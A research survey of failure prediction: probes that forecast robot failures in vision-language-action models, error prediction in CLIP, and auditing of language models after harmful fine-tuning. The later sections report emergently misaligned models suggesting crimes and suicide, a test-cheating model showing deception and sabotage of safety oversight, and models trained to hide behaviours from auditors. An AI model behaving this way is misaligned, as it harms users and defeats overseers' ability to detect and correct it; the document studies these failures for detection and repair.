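*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a probe designed to raise an alarm before the robot makes a mistake. It reads a middle layer of the robot model, layer 16 in GR00T-N1.7 and layer 18 in π₀.₅. At each step, it averages the representations of the main camera image, the wrist camera image and the instruction separately, then joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns these vectors into a failure score between 0 and 1.

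Gemini, Google's AI model, used video of each failed attempt to mark when the failure began. This was the moment the mistake became apparent or, if there was no clear mistake, the moment a human operator would have taken over. Labelling cost about one cent per failed attempt, so the main expense is running the attempts.

The team compared four ways of labelling the steps of a failed attempt. Successful attempts always had the label "success" throughout. The probe learned by minimising

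−Σ [w · yₜ log sₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − sₜ)],

where yₜ is 1 for "failure" and 0 for "success", and w gives the two labels equal total weight. The table shows the labels and the resulting scores on unseen tasks from LIBERO-X, a more varied set of 218 simulated tasks.

| More than 2.4 s before the failure | Last 2.4 s before it | After it | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
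| failure | failure | left out | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| success | failure | left out | 39.9% | 36.6% | 25.5% |
| success | failure | failure | 31.3% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| failure | failure | failure (as in SAFE) | 38.4% | 31.3% | 21.6% |

The score is the share of failures the probe detects before they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40% of successful attempts. Random alarms at the first step would score 20%. "New combinations" are tasks that combine familiar skills, objects and places in a new way. "New skills" are tasks that need an action missing from the training data, such as pressing a button.

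VLA-TuG uses the labels in the top row, which train the probe to treat the early steps of a failed attempt as failures. Park and colleagues and the FailureSpot team tried to avoid this. The methods have different aims, and flagging those early steps is right for a detector that has to predict a failure but not for one that has to recognise a failure in progress.

### Results on unseen tasks

The full dataset has 3,180 simulated attempts, of which 1,537 failed. To get enough failures on LIBERO-10, the team partly blocked the main camera's view in half of the attempts. They also ran 399 attempts at eight tasks on a real robot arm, and 254 failed. On LIBERO-X, they trained the probe on roughly 1,000 to 1,400 attempts, depending on which tasks they held out.

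The table compares early failure detection on unseen tasks for SAFE's two versions and a simple distance method. The distance method scores a step by whether its representation is closer to those of past failures or past successes.

| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE, recurrent | SAFE, summed scores | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π₀.₅ | 47.9% | 34.9% | 39.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 29.2% |
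| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2% | 40.4% | 42.3% | 30.6% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0% | 41.2% | 46.2% | 22.3% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0% | 30.1% | 23.5% | 15.9% |
| Real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.6% |

VLA-TuG did best in four of the six settings, and its clearest advantage on LIBERO-X was on new skills. Its real-robot score of 25.8% is poor, close to the 20% for random alarms, and varied widely between test splits. VLA-TuG did better on new attempts at familiar tasks, scoring 47.6% on the real robot and 67% to 75% in simulation. The distance method beat VLA-TuG on some familiar tasks but fell from 71.2% to 15.9% on new skills.

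Park and colleagues got much better results on a different real robot, with 91% and 97% accuracy on unseen tasks in two settings. But they counted an alarm as correct even if it came after the failure had begun, which is a much easier test.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score becomes an alarm only when somebody chooses a threshold. Calibration means choosing it so that the error rates stay within stated limits. SAFE uses conformal prediction, which limits false alarms using successful attempts kept out of training. In a simple version, one takes the highest score from each of n successful attempts, sorts them from low to high, and sets the threshold at number

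k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 19 attempts and α = 0.2, k is 16. A new successful attempt is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it lands above the threshold in four cases out of 20.

The method provides no information about how many failures the detector will miss, and it needs enough successful attempts for calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful real-robot attempts for calibration in each run. With 12, k exceeds n for any α below 1/13, so no threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate under about 8%.

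On LIBERO-X they had more, and used a method called Learn-then-Test to limit both false alarms and missed failures. For each possible threshold, it tests whether the calibration results would be very unlikely if the true error rates were outside the limits. Suppose the limit on false alarms is 20% and 80 successful attempts are available. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of six or fewer false alarms would be

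P(X ≤ 6) = Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(80, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8⁸⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0018.

The team required a probability of at most 0.0025, which allowed at most six false alarms. To guarantee a rate below 20%, the probe's observed rate must therefore be 7.5% or less. With less data, the gap between the observed and guaranteed rates has to be wider.

With this 20% limit on false alarms, the method could also guarantee early detection of at least 35% of failures in only seven of 14 runs. In the other seven it gave no threshold, so the user at least knows that the probe isn't good enough. On familiar tasks, both guarantees held in all seven runs that had a threshold. On unseen tasks, where the mathematics no longer applies, the false-alarm limit held in five of those seven runs and the detection target in four. Conformal prediction kept to the false-alarm limit in only three of 14 runs on unseen tasks.

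Learn-then-Test reduces false alarms mainly by raising fewer alarms overall. On unseen tasks, its false-alarm rate averaged 15.5% and it detected 37% of failures early, while conformal prediction with the same probe had a 37% false-alarm rate and detected 62% of failures early.

The two limits also give a lower bound on the chance that an alarm is right. If a share π of all attempts fail, this chance is at least

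πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α),

where β is the guaranteed share of failures detected. On LIBERO-X, about 58% of attempts fail, so with α = 0.2 and β = 0.35 the bound is about 70%. For a robot that fails only 10% of the time, the same probe guarantees only 16%, so most of its alarms could be false.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A probe can predict failures by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything going wrong. These probes seem to do this to some extent. For one robot model on LIBERO-10, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had barely moved, so it must have been responding mostly to the instruction and the starting scene.

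VLA-TuG may do the same. It is trained to recognise from the start that an attempt will fail, and its early-detection score is highest when the alarm comes at the first step. When the team labelled only the last 2.4 seconds before the mistake as failure, the score on new skills fell from 39.0% to 25.5%. None of the baselines predicts failure from the starting scene alone, so we can't tell how close such a simple method would come to this result.

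An early warning could still reflect a real cause. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot handled the wrong object, and a hidden layer might show that choice before the arm reaches the object. VLA-TuG was also trained to predict the type of failure, and it should do this well if it detects such causes. On new skills, however, it predicted the right type at its first alarm only 20.3% of the time, averaged over seven types, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

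Zhu and colleagues' experiment more clearly separates difficulty from what happens during an attempt. The failure rate depended on the type of disturbance, and ranged from 27.5% when objects were in a new layout to 77.5% when the camera had moved. Predicting failures from the type alone, as estimated from the first image and instruction, gave an AUROC of 67%. Their full predictor, which also uses the robot's movements and hidden representations, reached 69% after ten movements and 85% after 60. No attempt had ended by then, so the improvement must come from what happened during the attempts.

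The robot's movements explain much of this. In the same experiment, a predictor using only the movements scored 78% after 60 steps. ActProbe, which uses only the movements and the instruction, scored 81%, about the same as SAFE. Adding hidden representations to the movements and disturbance type raised the score from 79% to 85%, so the hidden layers contain extra information. However, Zhu and colleagues caution that what drives their predictor's score isn't necessarily the physical cause of a failure.

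Testing whether a hidden feature causes failure would require changing the feature and seeing whether the robot then succeeds. Podolinsky and colleagues show a few attempts in which an alarm pauses the robot, a person or a simple program corrects its position, and the robot goes on to succeed. These attempts show that a timely alarm can be useful, but they don't show why the original attempt would have failed, because the correction changed the robot's position rather than the feature.

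### Naming the features behind errors

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), from the team behind FailureSpot, was also designed to make failure prediction easier to interpret. It uses a sparse autoencoder to predict when CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, misclassify images. The autoencoder rewrites representations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network as 49,152 features. The method averages each feature over the parts of the image and passes the 300 strongest to a small network that predicts whether the classification is right.

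The dataset contains original images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, copies with noise, blur and other corruptions, and copies deliberately altered to fool the model. The predictor has to distinguish the model's correct answers from its errors on each kind of image.

Training has three stages. First, the sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild representations of the ImageNet training images. Next, the small network learns to predict errors using 5% of the labelled dataset. Finally, both train together on another 5%. The dataset includes every image from three training sets, about 1.4 million before counting the altered copies, so the two 5% samples together contain at least 130,000 labelled images.

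The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. SuperMentor is an earlier method that trains a separate network on the images and does not use CLIP's hidden layers.

| Dataset | FailSAE | Without the final stage | Original representations | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 82.1% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet | 81.4% | 70.2% | 64.6% | 77.6% |

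FailSAE did best on all three, but it beat SuperMentor by only two to five points. Most of what it predicts can therefore be learned from the image alone, which suggests that it largely recognises difficult images. Its lead also depends on the final stage, in which the sparse autoencoder adapts to predicting errors. Without that stage, FailSAE did worse than SuperMentor.

Ma and colleagues took the 1,000 features most often active in each group of images to see which concepts accompany errors. They called a feature class-specific if the images that activated it most came from few classes, and ambiguous if they came from many. Of the 1,000 features for correct answers, 703 were class-specific, compared with 586 for errors on ordinary images, 616 for corrupted images and 627 for deliberately altered ones.

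When CLIP misclassified corrupted photographs of triumphal arches, a feature for the underside of an arch was no longer among the most active. The same happened to a feature for two-door convertibles when CLIP misclassified sports cars. Features that responded to a general visual style took their place. Naming features makes an error easier to understand, but many features have no clear name. When people examined the 2,458 features with the strongest average activation, they found a consistent class-related concept in only 627.

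The loss of class-specific features could also be a result of the image's difficulty rather than a separate cause of the error. Blur hides the details of an arch, so we would expect a feature for those details to weaken whether or not it affects CLIP's answer.

Ma and colleagues went further than the robot studies by trying to correct the errors. When an attacker had added a misleading patch to an image, they covered one region at a time until the predictor predicted with high confidence that CLIP's answer would be right. This corrected 81.2% of such errors on ImageNet, which is good evidence that the predictor can locate the patch that caused the error, but it doesn't test the named features.

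To test whether the features influence CLIP's output, the researchers changed them directly. CLIP had misclassified a corrupted picture of a truck as an automobile. They set the features associated with "automobile" to zero, rebuilt the representation and passed it back to CLIP, which then classified the picture as a truck. This shows that those features influenced the answer, but it is a single example, and the paper gives no success rate for this kind of correction.

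## Comparing a language model before and after harmful fine-tuning

Ma and colleagues changed features inside CLIP to correct an answer, but gave only one example. Researchers have tested such changes much more thoroughly in language models that became harmful after fine-tuning. The developer also still has the version from before fine-tuning, which is a natural choice of performing model for the comparison.

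### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. It fits the definition of a generalisation failure only loosely, because the model does what it was trained to do on programming requests, and the unwanted behaviour appears on questions unlike those in the training data.

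Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and correct answers caused none.

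The team measured misalignment with 44 prompts from Betley's study, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

### Ranking features by how much they changed

Wang and colleagues gave the 44 prompts to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and recorded the representations at its middle layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrote each token's representation using a list of 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at once. For each feature i, they calculated

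Δᵢ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before,

where the averages cover all tokens except the fixed instructions that open each conversation. A feature that averages 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards scores 0.5. One autoencoder can serve both versions because brief fine-tuning leaves most of the model's representations similar.

They ranked the features by Δᵢ, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. One misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features.

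### Steering as a causal test

A feature may become more active without causing the harmful answers, just as an attention pattern can predict success without contributing to it. Wang and colleagues tested for causes by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the representation while the model writes its answer:

h′ = h + α·dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction the autoencoder uses for feature i, and α sets the strength. If the feature causes misalignment, a positive α should make the original model harmful, and a negative α should make the fine-tuned model behave better.

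The team first steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength. Strong steering can make answers incoherent, so for the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They selected ten features that made the original model misaligned and, when the steering was reversed, reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

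The strongest of the ten features had the tenth-largest increase in activation. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving the model a new personality. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely, but they also behave badly in other situations. As evidence, steering towards the toxic persona made the original model better at predicting the answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting those in nearly every good-advice dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds evidence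 from persona directions extracted before any misaligned model existed, with random directions as a control.

Some of the best ten features out of 1,000 might have worked by chance. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, when they repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on correct answers in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They then picked about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features chosen at random from those that had changed most.

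| Model | Misaligned answers, selected features | Misaligned answers, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

These are averages over features, each steered at its best strength. Only about a fifth of the selected features caused misalignment, but some had large effects. In the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, steering a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. A feature may therefore have a larger effect when steered than it had during fine-tuning. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering the features that caused the most misalignment also did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions.

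A large change in activation does not reliably indicate that a feature matters. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation change and the effect of steering it. The ten features that Wang and colleagues selected ranked between 10th and 573rd, so an auditor who examined only the top 30 would have found just one of them.

Looking only at increases in activation also misses part of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The feature that fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that best repaired these models did little to make the original model harmful when weakened. They seem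 to protect against misalignment, so losing them may not be enough to cause it.

### Telling misaligned models from aligned ones

The change in the toxic persona feature, averaged over the 44 prompts, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Some of the top features could separate them accurately using any one of the 44 prompts, but less accurately using unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues measured this on models they had already analysed, so the results don't show how well the features would detect a new kind of harmful fine-tuning.

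An auditor could usually have detected the misaligned models by reading their answers. If each answer has a 15% chance of being misaligned, the probability of seeing at least one misaligned answer to the 44 prompts is

1 − (1 − 0.15)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.999.

If the chance is 1% per answer, this probability falls to about 36%. The feature is therefore most useful when harmful answers are rare or when the prompts don't elicit them.

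Wang and colleagues report two such cases. In the first, they mixed correct and incorrect examples in the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% incorrect examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The model's misalignment score on the 44 prompts was zero, but the feature was more active, and the model showed more deception and sabotage of safety oversight in separate tests.

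The cheating model is better evidence than the mixed-data experiment that hidden layers can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the answers to the same prompts. In the mixed-data experiment, an alarm at 5% might be false, since the model may never give a harmful answer.

The feature can also miss bad behaviour. Some models gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on human-written text, even though the toxic persona feature was not very active. These models also produced many incoherent answers, and Wang and colleagues think their misalignment had a different cause.

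The procedure also started from prompts already known to expose the problem. An auditor looking for an unknown failure would have no such prompts, so the team repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each of the nine harmful fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came between 45th and 73rd. Two of the ten selected features dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor who read descriptions of the top 100 features could therefore have suspected the problem, but would still have needed suitable prompts to confirm it by steering.

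In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's representations of the fine-tuning data and the test prompts in moderately to highly similar directions, which helps to explain why the data can be used in place of the prompts. They also found that a model's representations of the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This might allow a developer to identify the riskiest questions in advance.

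### Repair with about 140 examples

Wang and colleagues found that a little more fine-tuning could reverse the misalignment. They trained the model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code on secure code instead. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 examples, though they give the total as 120), its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

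The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. When the team used health advice for the repair, the toxic persona feature became less active but stayed above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Comparing features helped the team check the repair, but the repair itself used only correct examples and required no knowledge of the hidden layers.

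### Differences on the first few words of unrelated text

An auditor may not know what a model was fine-tuned on, let alone which prompts would expose a failure. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to work out the subject of the fine-tuning from unrelated text. They passed 10,000 samples of ordinary text through the model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculated the average difference

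δⱼ = (1/10,000) · Σ (h_after − h_before).

This method needs no sparse autoencoder or labels. To interpret δⱼ, the researchers inserted it while the model processed an unrelated prompt and checked which words then had the highest probability. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". They also used δⱼ to steer the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 ordinary requests. Under this steering, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee.

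They tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to express a love of cats. GPT-5, acting as an investigator, received the likely words and the steered answers and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the general idea was roughly right.

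| Information available to the investigator | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These results show that the differences reveal what a model was trained on, but not necessarily that it will fail. The investigator could score 2 on a misaligned model by naming the subject, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. From the differences alone, the investigator reliably detected bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

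Minder and colleagues also tested why the traces are so clear. They ran both versions of a model on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned representation that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original:

h̃ = P·h_before + (I − P)·h_after, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I leaves a vector unchanged. All three models the team tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The team concludes that the models had overfitted, because every fine-tuning document was about the same subject and a constant push towards that subject always helped.

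### More realistic models

Minder and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning may make these models unrealistically easy to examine. When they added one ordinary text for every ten documents about a false fact, the traces became much weaker. When they used equal numbers of ordinary texts and false-fact documents, none of the investigators averaged above 2. Minder and colleagues also found no clear traces of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and only faint ones in models adapted to fields such as biomedical images.

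When the team mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful advice, emergent misalignment persisted but its traces weakened. The investigator still did better with the differences than with 50 questions alone.

Emergent misalignment may depend on artificial data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on them did.

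Comparing the model's outputs may be a better way to find traces of fine-tuning than reading its hidden layers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token. They counted how often each token was among those whose scores had risen most, and used the most frequent ones as clues. This worked better than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture they tried, from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. The newer method, which Minder also worked on, still requires both versions of the model, but not access to their hidden layers.

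In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

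Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although they helped in some cases. For one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoders raised successful attempts from one to eight out of 16, while two tools that used only prompts reached 15. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, tools that used hidden layers did worse on average than chat alone. However, none of these tools compared the model with its original version, so the experiment doesn't show how well Wang and colleagues' comparison would work on such models.

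### The cost of a comparison with 44 prompts

The 44 prompts are a small part of the data that Wang and colleagues' method needs. Their sparse autoencoder was trained on 136 billion tokens of text. At one answer per prompt, steering with each of 1,000 features produces 44,000 answers to grade, and trying 15 strengths for each of 40 features adds 26,400. The table compares the requirements of the four methods that use the original model or a harmless counterpart.

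| Source | Inputs for the comparison | Helper models | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 44 prompts | autoencoder trained on 136 billion tokens; a grader | prompts that expose the harm |
| Vetter and colleagues | 44 prompts | ready-made autoencoders; a grader | a model fine-tuned on correct answers; people to select features |
| Minder and colleagues | first 5 tokens of 10,000 texts | GPT-5 to interpret the differences; graders | the original model |
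| Kocher and colleagues | ordinary web text | GPT-5 to interpret the words | next-token scores from both models |

A developer who checks many fine-tuned versions of one model can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for each comparison. A smaller autoencoder may be enough for some purposes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes autoencoders trained directly on the differences between two models, using only 250,000 tokens.

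A developer who fine-tunes a model already has the earlier version, but an outside auditor may not. The comparison can also use an older version than the one that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues could still identify the false facts in a fine-tuned chat model by comparing it with the base model from before its chat training.

The comparison shows only what fine-tuning changed, so the model must also behave well before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training that gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before they fine-tuned it. In about half of these answers, it recommended suicide to someone asking for help with an everyday problem.
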